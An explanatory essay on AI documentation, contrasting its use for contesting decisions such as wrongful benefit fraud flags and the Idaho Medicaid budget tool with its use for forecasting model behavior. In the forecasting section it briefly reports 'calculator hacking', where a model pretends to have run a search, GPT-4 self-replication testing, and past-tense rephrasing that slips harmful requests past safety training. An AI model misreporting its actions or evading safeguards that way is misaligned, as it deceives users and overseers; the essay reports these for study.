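# Documentation for contestability versus documentation for prediction of AI behavior

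## What AI documentation is and what the two traditions want from it

AI documentation is the written record that developers make of the data, models and products they build. It ranges from one-page summaries to technical reports of more than fifty pages. Winecoff and Bogen (2024) counted 37 proposed methods of documenting AI in *Improving Governance Outcomes Through AI Documentation*, a review for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties organization. They concluded that no single form can serve all readers equally. They also distinguish documentation from transparency. A company can document a system thoroughly and publish none of it, or publish a page that leaves out most of what its internal files contain.

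Researchers and advocates in the accountability tradition treat AI documentation as a way for outsiders and affected people to question AI systems and those who run them. The safety tradition treats it as evidence about how a model will behave, especially where failure would be severe.

### Models, tests and deployment

A machine-learning model is a program that gets its behavior from examples. Developers train it by running an algorithm that adjusts the numbers inside it until its outputs fit the example data well enough. A model that screens benefit claims, for instance, might learn from old claims and investigators' notes on which were fraudulent. Training a chatbot takes more steps. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) describes two stages. The model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of internet text, and further training then steers it towards answers that human raters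 prefer.

Before deploying a model, developers test it, usually by holding back part of the data during training and then counting the model's errors on that part. According to *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026), this count is a reliable guide to errors in use only if the held-back set is large enough and the cases the model meets later follow the same probability distribution as the data. The mix of inputs and circumstances a model meets in real use, called its deployment distribution, often differs from the test data. For example, claims filed in a recession differ from those filed in a boom, and people ask chatbots for things that no tester thought of. Much of what both traditions want from documentation concerns this gap between test and use.

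### Datasheets, model cards and system cards

In March 2018, *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet explaining how and why it was made and what it should be used for. The model was electronics, where every component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics and recommended uses. That October, *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the model card, a one- or two-page record of a trained model's intended uses, test results and limits.

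Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues at Meta proposed system cards in February 2022, in *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*. According to Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022), a product usually combines several models with ordinary software, so a card for one model gives an incomplete picture of what the product does. Meta's first system card explained to everyday users how Instagram ranks the posts in their feed.

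The term "system card" now usually means a long report on a model's risks, tests and safeguards, although usage is loose. OpenAI published one in March 2023 for GPT-4, then its newest language model, and credited model cards and earlier system cards as its inspiration. The report covered social stereotypes in the model's output, as well as a preliminary outside test of whether the model could copy itself and gather resources on its own. The testers concluded that it probably could not yet do so. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) lists OpenAI and Anthropic as publishers of system cards, while Google prefers the term "model card" and Microsoft issues "Transparency Notes" that serve much the same purpose.

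### A claimant who wants to dispute a refusal

Suppose a woman loses her job and is refused unemployment benefit because software has wrongly flagged her claim as probable fraud. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar et al., 2022) reports that Michigan's MIDAS system falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases of unemployment fraud. Brian Russell, a father of two young children, had to file for bankruptcy after the system flagged him, and the state took two years to clear him.

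The claimant needs contestability, which is the ability of affected people, or others acting for them, to dispute a decision or a system and have it reviewed and changed. The proper scope of the idea is disputed. For *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) read 65 submissions to the Australian government on its proposed AI ethics framework, which they believe was the first to make contestability a core principle. Submitters agreed that contestability is about protecting individuals but did not agree on what it is.

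Huang and Grote prefer a narrow definition, on which contestability means giving a person information she can use as a basis for demanding that someone revoke a decision. The information need only show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review. They treat whether the model should be used at all as a separate question, which they call justification. The broader sense fits the accountability tradition better, since much of its work criticizes whole systems. But the narrow one highlights a difficulty for the claimant. A model card describes how a model performs across everyone, but she is contesting a single decision, which can be wrong even if the model performs equally well for every demographic group.

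A fraud flag can be wrong in more than one way. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) formalizes this in a scheme that can be applied to fraud flags. Let *y* be 1 if the claim is fraudulent and 0 if it is honest. The agency cannot observe *y*. It has a record of the claimant's details, *x̃*, which may contain mistakes, and a model that estimates the probability of fraud from that record, *p̂(x̃)*. The software flags the claim if *p̂(x̃)* exceeds a threshold *τ* that the agency has chosen. The flag is "normatively contestable" if it does not match *y*, meaning the claimant is honest. It is "epistemically contestable" if it does not match the result that the claimant's correct details *x* and the true probability *p(x)* would have produced under the same threshold.

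The software can apply the agency's rule correctly and still be wrong about her. This happens if the agency flags every score above 0.8 and nine in ten people with exactly her circumstances are cheating, but she is not. To overturn that flag, she needs further evidence about herself. If the agency has instead recorded her earnings wrongly, she needs to see the record.

The related term "recourse" has two meanings. In law, it is a way to obtain a remedy, such as the claimant's unpaid benefit and perhaps compensation for what the delay cost her. In machine learning, it usually has the narrower meaning of a change a person can make to get a different output. Freiesleben and colleagues use a loan to explain the difference. Recourse in the machine-learning sense assumes that the bank was right to refuse an applicant because she would have defaulted. She pays off some debts, applies again, and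 this time gets the loan and repays it. Contestability applies when the applicant would have repaid the first loan. The claimant wants legal recourse because she has committed no fraud, and advice on how to look less like a fraudster is not much use to her.

Documents matter to a person contesting an algorithmic harm because she starts with almost no information about the system. *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* (2024), a study of public defenders in the United States, cites earlier research in which a lack of available documentation made it harder for plaintiffs to contest such harms. The plaintiffs also had trouble persuading courts to hear them and lacked recognized expertise, and better documents would not obviously have solved either problem.

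She may also find that the problem extends beyond her own claim. A functionality failure occurs when a deployed system does not do what its makers sell it to do or what its operators use it for. Raji and colleagues concede that the concept is hard to define. Functionality can't quite be defined as fitness for the intended use, because some intended uses are impossible, such as reading criminality from a face. It can't be defined as matching the vendor's claims either, because a vendor can choose a specification that falls short of the problem. "Meeting stakeholder expectations" is too broad, since it covers nearly every ethical complaint about AI. They still think the concept is useful because a product that does not work has no place on the market, so nobody has to weigh its benefits and drawbacks as they would for one that works. Evidence of a functionality failure would also help everyone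 else who received the same letter as the claimant.

### An evaluator who must speak before release

The other reader is an evaluator who works for an AI developer or for an outside body that tests models. The developer plans to release a new general-purpose model within weeks. Before the release, the evaluator has to state what the model will do once millions of people are using it. At this stage there is no decision to appeal and no injured party.

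The evaluator produces a behavioral forecast, which states in advance how often a model will do a defined thing under defined conditions. "The model is safe" is not a forecast in this sense, nor is a test score without a claim about real use. In an example from OpenAI, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) estimated rates for 20 kinds of misbehavior by having new models answer messages from earlier real conversations. One was "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The predicted rate for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 per 100,000, but the rate in actual use was 35.2 per 100,000.

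So the forecast was too low by a factor of about 21, which is a large error. It still counts as a forecast because it named a behavior, a rate and a setting precisely enough for anyone with the data to calculate that error. The team froze its GPT-5.4 predictions after the model's release but before looking at the measurements. Those predictions meet the definition, though they would not have helped anyone decide whether to release the model. Williams and colleagues want developers to put such predictions in system cards, together with the later checks.

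The hardest part of the job is novel behavior, which is either a new kind of behavior or a familiar one in a situation that earlier tests did not cover. Calculator hacking was a new kind when it appeared with GPT-5.1. As an example of familiar behavior in an untested situation, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes harmful requests that get past a model's safety training when rephrased in the past tense. It concludes that testing before release cannot anticipate every failure, because the possible uses are too varied.

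Prediction can be partial, however. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), a theoretical paper, asks what observers can infer about an AI's choices in a changed environment from its behavior in a familiar one. It calls the AI weakly predictable in the changed environment if observers can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if they can rule out all but one. Weak predictability could be most of what an evaluator needs if the disastrous decision is among those ruled out.

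### Overlap, and what remains to be explained

The two traditions are largely separate, but some researchers work in both. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) analyzed 6,442 papers on AI safety and AI ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. These categories are wider than documentation, but they roughly track the two traditions. In this sample, 83% of co-authorship links join people in the same field, and 5% of the papers supply more than 85% of the connections between fields. About half of the researchers with two or more papers had published work matching keywords from both fields. One keyword was enough to put a researcher in the mixed group, so the true share who work on both is probably a good deal lower, but it is not negligible.

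The documents themselves show the same mixture. Mitchell and colleagues, including Raji and Gebru, wrote that affected people might use a model card "to pursue remedies" and that such reporting encourages "forward-looking" analysis. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) are concerned with the safety of the most capable models, but they also complain that outsiders have little ability to "scrutinize or contest" those models' effects. They propose independent auditors with access to confidential information because they doubt that public documents are enough. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also criticizes current practice and calls for documentation that reliably reduces risk "rather than merely increasing transparency".

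The two traditions clearly disagree in part about facts. In 2022 Raji and colleagues called the fear of humans losing control of an AI system "extremely premature", partly because so many deployed systems did not work at all. The following year OpenAI had outsiders test GPT-4 for the ability to replicate itself. Someone who expects AI products to fail at ordinary jobs will look for different evidence from someone who expects them to become dangerously capable. Models have also changed a great deal since then.

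The burden of proof also falls on different people. According to Huang and Grote, a person contesting a decision has to find the error herself, while developers and the authorities that use a model have to show that the model is reliable. No improvement in measurement would remove this difference.

Suppose the claimant's lawyer and the evaluator agreed on every relevant fact, including how often the benefit software is wrong, how well tests predict behavior in use, and how many people have ever won a remedy with the help of a model card. If they would still ask for different documents, they disagree at least partly about what documentation is for, and more testing will not settle that part of the disagreement. Otherwise, better evidence should bring the two traditions together.

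## What model cards and datasheets record, and for whom

The claimant's lawyer and the evaluator may well start from the same document. Mitchell and colleagues divided the model card into nine parts, suggested prompts for each, and said developers could tailor the list to the model and its readers. If the vendor of the benefit agency's fraud software had published a full card, each part would have given an outsider something to ask about.

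| Part of the card | What the developer records | A question for the vendor or the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Who built the model, when, which version, what type, and where to send comments | Is this the version that flagged my claim? |
| Intended use | The tasks and users the developer had in mind, and uses that are out of scope | Did you build it to refuse benefit, or only to pick claims for a person to check? |
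| Factors | Groups of people, instruments and surroundings that may change performance | Did you expect it to do worse for seasonal workers? |
| Metrics | The measures of error, the decision threshold, and the uncertainty in the figures | Why do you flag every score above 0.8, and what would happen at 0.9? |
| Evaluation data | The test data, the reason for choosing it, and any processing | Did the test claims resemble the ones the agency handles? |
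| Training data | The same for the data the model learned from, where the developer can disclose it | Did the model learn from proven fraud or from investigators' suspicions? |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor, separately and in combination | How often does it flag honest people like me? |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, effects on people's lives, risks, and steps to reduce them | Did you foresee that a wrong flag could leave someone without an income? |
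| Caveats and recommendations | Gaps in the testing and advice on use | Whom did your tests leave out? |

Some of these parts are more useful to a critic than their names suggest. Under "Factors", the developer lists the conditions that probably matter and the conditions actually tested, and explains any difference. Mitchell and colleagues' sample card, for a model that detects smiles in photographs, lists race and skin type among the relevant factors, but the test data had labels only for gender and age. A reader can therefore tell, without access to the model, that nobody had checked its errors by race.

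"Intended use" gives critics a standard to hold the operator to. The second sample card covers a model that rates how toxic an online comment seems, and it excludes fully automated moderation and judgments about specific individuals. If a forum let the model delete comments on its own, a banned user could cite that exclusion. The card also shows why the version number matters. Version 1 did badly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", while version 5 performed much more evenly. Someone whose comments version 1 had suppressed would need that version's results as evidence, and would lose them if the developer overwrote the old card.

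### Datasheets

Mitchell and colleagues meant the card to complement documents such as the datasheet, which covers data in far more detail. The 2021 version by Gebru and colleagues contains 57 questions in seven groups, which roughly follow the life of a dataset:

- Motivation: who made the dataset, for what purpose, and who paid for it.
- Composition: what each record contains, what errors it has, and whether the records represent the larger population.
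- Collection: how the makers got the data, and whether the people in it knew and consented.
- Preprocessing and labeling: what the makers changed or removed, and whether they kept the raw data.
- Uses: what people have done with the dataset, and what nobody should do with it.
- Distribution: who can have it, and under what restrictions.
- Maintenance: whom to contact, whether there is a list of corrections, and how long personal data may be kept.

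Answers about the labels would probably be the most valuable to the claimant. One question covers whether the makers observed each piece of data directly, took it from people's reports or inferred it, and whether anyone verified it. If the training labels came from investigators' unchecked notes, the model learned to agree with the investigators. A test against more of the same notes would also measure agreement with them, so the vendor could report high accuracy for a model that repeats the investigators' mistakes. The evaluator would care more about whether the data represents the population.

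On the advice of lawyers who reviewed a draft, Gebru and colleagues dropped datasheet questions about whether a dataset complied with regulations and substituted factual ones, such as whether people could withdraw their consent. The answers give outsiders facts they can use to argue that someone broke a rule, but no admission that anyone did. Datasheets are also meant to help dataset creators themselves, by making them think about what they are doing, which is why Gebru and colleagues did not want software to fill them in.

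### The intended readers, and what developers may leave out

Mitchell and colleagues listed seven kinds of reader for the model card: AI practitioners, developers of other models, software developers who build on the model, policymakers, organizations deciding whether to adopt it, people with some knowledge of machine learning who want to adapt it, and people whom the model affects. Most of these readers are choosing, building or regulating something. Mitchell and colleagues suggested in half a sentence that affected people might pursue remedies, but did not explain how a person would use a card to get one. Gebru and colleagues ranked their readers more openly. They intended datasheets for the creators and users of datasets, and said they "may be valuable" to others, including journalists, consumer advocates and people affected by the resulting models.

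Developers can also withhold much and still follow the proposal. Mitchell and colleagues did not want the "Model details" section to force anyone to reveal private information or proprietary training techniques. Where training data is proprietary or under a non-disclosure agreement, they asked only for basic facts, such as how the data is distributed across groups. The sample toxicity card says little about its training data except that it is proprietary and includes comments from online forums. This concession is reasonable if the aim is to get companies to publish anything, but it lets them leave out some of the information the claimant most needs, because wrong labels in the training data could explain why she was flagged.

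The format also does not guarantee that a card is accurate. Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a card's accuracy depends on its writer's integrity, and they doubted that anyone could soon standardize cards enough to prevent misleading ones. They recommended supplementing cards with outside audits, adversarial testing and user feedback. They also intended the card to accompany a model after a careful review had found that the model's foreseeable benefits outweigh its risks. The evaluator described earlier needs evidence before that decision, so a card that appears with the release comes too late for her unless the developer has shared its contents internally.

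### Results for each group

Mitchell and colleagues put most weight on disaggregated evaluation, which means reporting test results separately for each group of people or each condition. The arithmetic is simple. For a fraud model, a false positive (FP) is an honest claim that the software flags, and a true negative (TN) is an honest claim that it lets through. The false positive rate is the share of honest claims that it flags:

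false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

Take a test on 10,000 honest claims, of which 9,000 come from group A and 1,000 from group B.

| | Honest claims | Wrongly flagged (FP) | Let through (TN) | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 9,000 | 180 | 8,820 | 2% |
| Group B | 1,000 | 120 | 880 | 12% |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 300 | 9,700 | 3% |

If the vendor publishes only the bottom row, an honest claimant in group B will think that her risk of a wrong flag was 3%, when it was 12%. The overall rate is an average weighted by group size (0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 12%), so small groups barely affect it. If group B made up 1% of honest claims instead of 10%, the overall rate would be 2.1%, and anyone who saw only that figure would think the software treated the two groups almost equally.

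The claimant still cannot work out from the false positive rate how likely it is that a flag is wrong. For this she needs the false discovery rate, the share of flagged claims that are honest, which depends on how many cheats the software catches. In group B, the false positive rate is 12% and the software flags 120 honest claims. If it also catches 80 cheats, 120 of its 200 flags are wrong, or 60%. If it catches 480, 120 of its 600 flags are wrong, or 20%. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that developers list several such measures and state which ones they prioritized and why, because different people care about different errors. In their example, people who run a surveillance system may worry most about missed targets, while the people under surveillance may worry most about false alarms.

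Small groups also make the figures less certain. With 1,000 honest claims from group B, a 95% confidence interval around the 12% runs from about 10% to 14%. With only 50 honest claims, 6 of them wrongly flagged, the rate would still be 12%, but the interval would run from about 6% to 24%. Combining factors, as Mitchell and colleagues want developers to do, makes the groups smaller and the figures less certain still. They have a good reason, which they illustrate with a failed 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges reasoned that the company hired many women and many Black people. But the women were White secretaries, and the Black people were men in its factories. Separate figures for sex and race would not have shown this.

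A table of this kind can support prediction as well as complaint. Mitchell and colleagues call group analysis forward-looking because it helps readers start to judge how fair a system's future outcomes will be. Suppose the agency plans to use the software in a region where half of honest claimants belong to group B. If the rates within the two groups stay at 2% and 12%, the overall false positive rate there will be 7%, more than double the published figure. The claimant's lawyer could use the same two rates to argue that the system is unfair, so at this level one table serves both traditions.

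The forecast depends on its assumption, though. A recession might change what honest claims look like within each group, and then both rates could change. Reweighting also can't predict behavior in situations that nobody tested, because the table has no rows for them.

### What developers actually fill in

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) was the first large count of what model cards contain. It examined 74,970 model repositories that were on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, in October 2022. Only 32,111, or 43%, had a card, though these accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Using keywords to detect sections, the study found a training section in 74.3% of cards, a limitations section in 17.4%, an evaluation section in 15.4% and an environmental impact section in 2.0%. Software had generated about 85% of the environmental sections from a template,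 the kind of automation that Gebru and colleagues had warned against for datasheets.

Cards for the 100 most downloaded models were better, with 47% including an evaluation section and 39% a section on limitations. But the evaluation sections tended to report totals for a whole test set, like the bottom row of the table above without the other two rows. Such totals can hide errors in subgroups.

More recent studies find that nearly all popular models have cards. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines the 500 most downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face in January 2026. (A model is open-weight if its developer publishes the numbers set in training, so that anyone can download and run it.) Of the 500 models, 99.6% had a card and 75.2% had safety-specific fields, but only 21.2% had a policy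 on acceptable use.

The 75.2% figure probably overstates how much useful content there is. Chae and colleagues searched for safety-related keywords, and they complain that many safety sections give only broad warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", without describing any test or observed failure. Neither the claimant nor the evaluator can do much with such warnings. The keyword results do suggest which risks developers write about. Terms related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers appeared in the documents for 256 models, and terms related to harmful bias in those for 183.

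A much larger study the same year gives lower figures. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, ran an automatic tool on 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The tool extracted a named dataset for 39.35% of them, technical limitations for 16.74%, a safety-risk assessment for 9.76% and a statement of intended use for none. The last result is hard to believe because many cards have a section on uses, and Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction method may affect which fields appear. The other percentages may be too low for the same reason. The figure for limitations is close to the 17.4% from 2022, but the samples and methods differ too much to conclude that nothing has changed.

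Small samples give a better idea of how thoroughly cards cover each topic. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) graded 100 Hugging Face cards by whether they covered each topic in detail, only mentioned it or left it out. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, computing requirements and evaluation metrics. About 60% addressed bias and fairness, often superficially. Across the documents they studied, they also counted 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information. This inconsistency would make it hard for a lawyer comparing two products to find the matching paragraphs.

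*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compares ten model cards with 43 ethical requirements, drawn largely from 26 guidelines. All ten cards covered the quality of data, training and results. Descriptions of the factors that influence accuracy were scarce, even though "Factors" is one of the nine parts of the original model card template. The sample is small, and half of the cards were ones that earlier studies had praised, so the results, if anything, overstate how complete ordinary cards are.

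The evidence conflicts on whether models with more users, and so more people asking questions, are better documented. Chae and colleagues found that downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how much governance language a model's documents contained; who the developer was mattered far more. *AdaQE-CG* (2026) reports that more popular models have more complete cards, as Liang and colleagues had found in 2022. These findings may both be right, because Chae and colleagues counted safety and governance terms for 500 very popular models, whereas the other two studies measured general completeness across a much wider range of models. A model that hardly anyone downloads may have no proper card, but among very popular models, more downloads need not mean a better card. *AdaQE-CG* also found that text-generation models, the most common type in its sample, had somewhat less complete cards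 than others.

Hugging Face is a poor guide to the largest companies, because many of them do not publish their best models there. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores such companies on 100 indicators covering how they build their models, what the models are, and what happens after release. In the latest edition, from December 2025, 13 companies averaged 41 points. IBM got 95, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. Training data was one of the weakest areas, as in both earlier editions. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, scored zero for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture.

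The average was 17 points lower than the year before, but Stanford CRFM had changed the indicators and made several of them harder to meet, so the drop doesn't measure how much less companies disclosed. The share of approached companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%, which is easier to interpret. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored considerably higher than those with consumer products. Four companies are weak evidence, but the result fits the idea that developers document for readers who can take their money elsewhere. The benefit claimant can't do that, because the agency chose the software for her.

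### Whether disclosure changes anything

Some people in the accountability tradition want more than better-filled cards. For *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?*, Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova (2024) interviewed 19 people from law and civil society between July and October 2023 and asked each to examine a completed example of a model card, datasheet or similar document. Participants thought the documents were worth having, but also that people rely too much on transparency to bring about change. One called transparency the least controversial thing to ask for and said it was often unclear what anyone then does with the information. Another read a company's notes on software that detects sentiment in text and thought the listed limitations were so serious that the company should not have been selling it. On this view, a document can make matters worse by making a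 bad product look responsibly managed.

Participants also doubted that companies would publish the documents that matter most. A company benefits from publicizing a model that works well, but its lawyers have reason to avoid documenting one with problems, because a written record of a harm shows that the company knew about it. A model can also cause harm without making errors. One participant who looked at a model card for face detection remarked that "a more accurate Big Brother isn't safer or better". A table of error rates broken down by group can't resolve that objection, which would still apply if the rates were equal.

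These are opinions rather than measured effects, and most participants were based in the United States. The interviewers worked at Microsoft, and some of the people they approached refused on moral grounds to take part in research funded by a technology company. Kawakami and colleagues therefore suspect that those who agreed were unusually sympathetic to the industry's efforts, which would make the participants' criticism more convincing.

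There is little direct evidence of what model cards accomplish. In an experiment by Liang and colleagues, a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. In one batch of 16 models, average weekly downloads rose by 29%, with no significant change in a comparison group. In the other batch of 26, downloads rose by about 2%, the same as in the comparison group, perhaps because of the Thanksgiving holiday. The larger increase shows only that a card may attract users, not whether anyone used one to avoid or contest a harm.

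A general version of the objection is that compulsory disclosures, such as nutrition labels and privacy notices, have often failed to help the people who receive them. Chae and colleagues reply that those failures mostly concern ordinary consumers, while the readers of model cards are technically capable developers who can act on what they learn. This is plausible, but it applies much better to the evaluator than to the claimant, who is in roughly the position of someone handed a privacy notice. She would need a lawyer, a journalist or an advocacy group to read the card for her.

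Chae and colleagues add that if voluntary documentation is inadequate, governments may impose heavier rules. One of the civil-society lawyers in the interviews made nearly the same point as a criticism, saying that such documents "help head off stronger regulation". Chae and colleagues seem to welcome that effect.

Kawakami and colleagues want developers to keep writing these documents, but to improve them by working with the people outside companies who have to use them. They also want regulation to give companies reasons to disclose bad news. Their participants asked for documents on unfinished models, while there is still time to object, and for a record of who decided what problem the model was meant to solve. Improving the documents seems the right response to the objection. The 12% in the worked example would not by itself restore anyone's benefit, but without it the claimant's lawyer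 would have to commission an audit or find dozens of other wrongly flagged people to establish the same fact. Its usefulness to her depends on whether a court or official has to consider it.

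## How a person uses documentation to challenge a decision

To challenge an automated decision, a person has to learn that a system was involved, find grounds to dispute the decision, get evidence, reach someone who can change it, and obtain a remedy. Failing at any step ends the challenge, so better evidence achieves little if people can't reach anyone with the power to change the decision. If four in five people completed each step, only about a third would complete all five (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

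The documents the benefit claimant needs depend on what she is disputing. If she thinks one output is wrong, she needs her own record and the rule the agency applied to it. If she objects to the design of the software, she needs to know how it performs across many claims and what data was used to build it. If she thinks no agency should use software to judge fraud, the most useful documents are those in which officials explained why they bought it. Huang and Grote's narrow definition covers only past decisions, and for simplicity they assume that no human took part in them. According to *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023), a design study of public-sector AI, most research on such disputes covers individual appeals or public participation early in development, which leaves out the choices developers make later.

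### The Idaho Medicaid case

*K.W. v. Armstrong*, a lawsuit over care for disabled adults in Idaho, included every step of a challenge. The adults qualified for care in an institution under Medicaid, the US public health program for people with low incomes, but had chosen to live at home or in the community. Each year an assessor scored their needs, and software called the budget tool turned the scores into a limit on what Medicaid would pay. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes the calculation for a plaintiff identified as K.C. The tool started from $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age, added $8,881.87 because of her living situation, and made further adjustments.

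The people affected did not know that the state was using an automated system. One of them, Matthew S., saw his budget fall from $52,000 to $34,000 with no explanation, his lawyer, Ritchie Eppink, told a US Senate committee (*Testimony of Ritchie Eppink*, 2023). When Eppink wrote to ask how the state turned assessments into budgets, the state's lawyers replied that the system was a "trade secret". A notice telling each person that software had helped set their budget, and how to object, would have helped at this point. A model card can't replace that notice, because people don't look up the card for a system they have never heard of.

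People could not check the calculation when they appealed. According to the plaintiffs' complaint, which Courthouse News reported in *What's the Big Secret?*, people who appealed could learn only what the assessor had entered and the resulting total. They could still argue that the budget was too small for their needs. K.W., a 30-year-old man with severe epilepsy, won with that argument when a hearing officer reversed a cut of more than $20,000. The decision applied only to that cut. The state kept using the same formula, and the next year it cut his budget again, by 29%.

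Thirteen people sued in 2012, and within weeks the court ordered the state to disclose the secret system, a fairly basic Excel spreadsheet with formulas in hidden cells. *Litigating Algorithms* (2018), the AI Now Institute's report on a workshop of lawyers and researchers, found that due process arguments worked particularly well against trade-secret claims in benefits cases. Due process is the constitutional right to fair procedure before the government takes something away.

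Disclosure did not make the cuts understandable. A state employee had used statistical software to predict people's spending from their assessments and past spending. Budgets had dropped after the department re-ran the model. Eppink asked several officials under oath why some budgets fell so far, and each pointed to a colleague. The department's internal documentation lacked the detail to answer the question. The plaintiffs paid three experts more than $40,000 to work out what the formulas did and what was wrong with them.

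Many of the problems came from the data. The state started with 3,512 participant records from 2009 and 2010 and discarded about 1,300 as plainly erroneous. Of the rest, 643 had Medicaid numbers that matched nothing in the state's systems, and others were incomplete or unbelievable, such as one person's budget of $24 million. Staff loaded 998 records into the statistical software, which could use only 733. The court said 66% of the records went unused, which appears to count from those left after the first discard. The share of the original 3,512 was 79%. One region of the state was also substantially underrepresented.

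A complete datasheet would have covered most of this. Staff did not determine at the time why the software had rejected 265 records, and filling in a datasheet might have prompted them to ask. But the plaintiffs could not have learned from a datasheet how many people were getting too little, because the state had never checked. They also could not have gotten an explanation from any document, because no official had one.

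The state argued that its final sample was still statistically significant and that the average participant used less than the authorized budget. The court replied that so many known errors pointed to unknown ones, and that "averages do not negate specifics". State officials estimated that the tool gave inadequate budgets to between 10% and 15% of participants, or roughly 360 to 540 people in a program of about 3,600. When staff reconsidered budgets by hand, they raised 62% of them. The people who got this second look presumably had the most reason to want it, so 62% is not an error rate for the whole program.

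By the time of the ruling, the state had abolished that reconsideration process. A program manager could still raise a budget, but only for "health and safety", a phrase that neither the legislature nor the department had defined. People whose requests were refused weren't told why. They could then go to a hearing officer, who could uphold a care manager's decision or send it back but had no authority to change a budget. A common worry about human review is that people defer to computers, and Eppink told Stanley (2017), in *Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence Decisionmaking Highlighted In Idaho ACLU Case*, that he thought the officials who relied on the formula had done so. But even a hearing officer who completely distrusted the formula couldn't have replaced its figure.

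Many participants also needed someone to argue for them, because disclosure alone would not have got them through a hearing. Almost 39% had no legal guardian, and a service coordinator who helped with appeals testified that most of her clients could not read the notice. Appeals took hours of gathering medical records and witnesses, and the state did not pay anyone specifically to do it.

In March 2016 the US District Court for the District of Idaho held that the tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived participants of their property and violated due process. It ordered the state to improve and regularly test the tool, define "health and safety", make sure everyone had a suitable representative, and let people use the scored assessment booklet in their appeals. The state had kept the booklet out of hearings, and the booklet's publisher had objected to copying. That June, the court's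 *Partial Declaratory Judgment* gave any person the right to inspect and copy the department's formulas, software and underlying data, and the manuals it used to train assessors, which is far more than a model card requires.

An early injunction returned the plaintiffs' budgets to their previous levels, but replacing the system has taken much longer. The restored funding was worth about $30 million a year, according to the ACLU's *Federal Court Rules Against Idaho Department of Health and Welfare*. The department then agreed to finish a fair replacement by 2020 but missed both that date and the judge's final deadline of 2022, according to ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025). In 2024 the court appointed a special master to speed up the work. The state still had no new system in place nearly 14 years after the suit began, according to the organization's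 case page, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, last updated in November 2025.

The plaintiffs' lawyers and paralegals spent more than 2,000 hours winning the ruling and reaching a settlement, even though the tool they challenged was a spreadsheet, in which anyone with the file can trace each figure by hand. A claimant facing a large machine-learning model would probably need more expert help, although AI tools may now make some of that analysis cheaper.

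### Rights to contest and to an explanation in Europe

European law gives people rights in advance that are meant to spare them this kind of litigation. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. If an organization makes such a decision because a contract requires it or because the person has consented, Article 22(3) gives that person the right to have a human intervene, to express their point of view and to contest the decision.

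This paragraph of Article 22 might not cover the benefit claimant, because a public agency would usually rely on a law that authorizes the automated decision, and the GDPR leaves it to that law to provide suitable safeguards. Article 22 would not apply at all if an official had made the decision and the software had only advised.

The GDPR also doesn't define what contesting a decision involves or when a reviewer must reverse one. Older rules for other kinds of disputes are more specific. In the United States, a credit cardholder who disputes a charge in writing within 60 days can withhold the disputed amount while the card company investigates, and the company must finish within 90 days. A comparable rule for benefits would keep the claimant's payments going during the review, as the injunction did in Idaho. American proposals for regulating automated decisions have mostly favored audits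 and impact assessments of whole systems over an individual right to object. An audit might have exposed Idaho's data problems years earlier, but it would not have given K.W. a hearing.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act applies to decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, even if a human makes the final decision. These systems include software that decides eligibility for public benefits. Anyone seriously affected by such a decision can ask the organization using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. A benefits claimant might learn from the answer that her reported earnings had raised her fraud score, and notice that the agency had recorded them wrongly, but she would not learn how often the software flags honest people.

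That information should be in the technical documentation, which the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to prepare before the system goes on the market. It covers the system's purpose, design, training data and test results, including its accuracy for particular groups. But it is written for regulators. The provider must keep it for ten years and give it to national authorities on request, and public bodies that protect fundamental rights can also ask for it. The agency using the system gets separate instructions with accuracy figures and known risks, while the public gets a short entry in an EU database. The claimant has no right to read the full file, so she would have to complain to an authority and hope that it reads the file with her case in mind.

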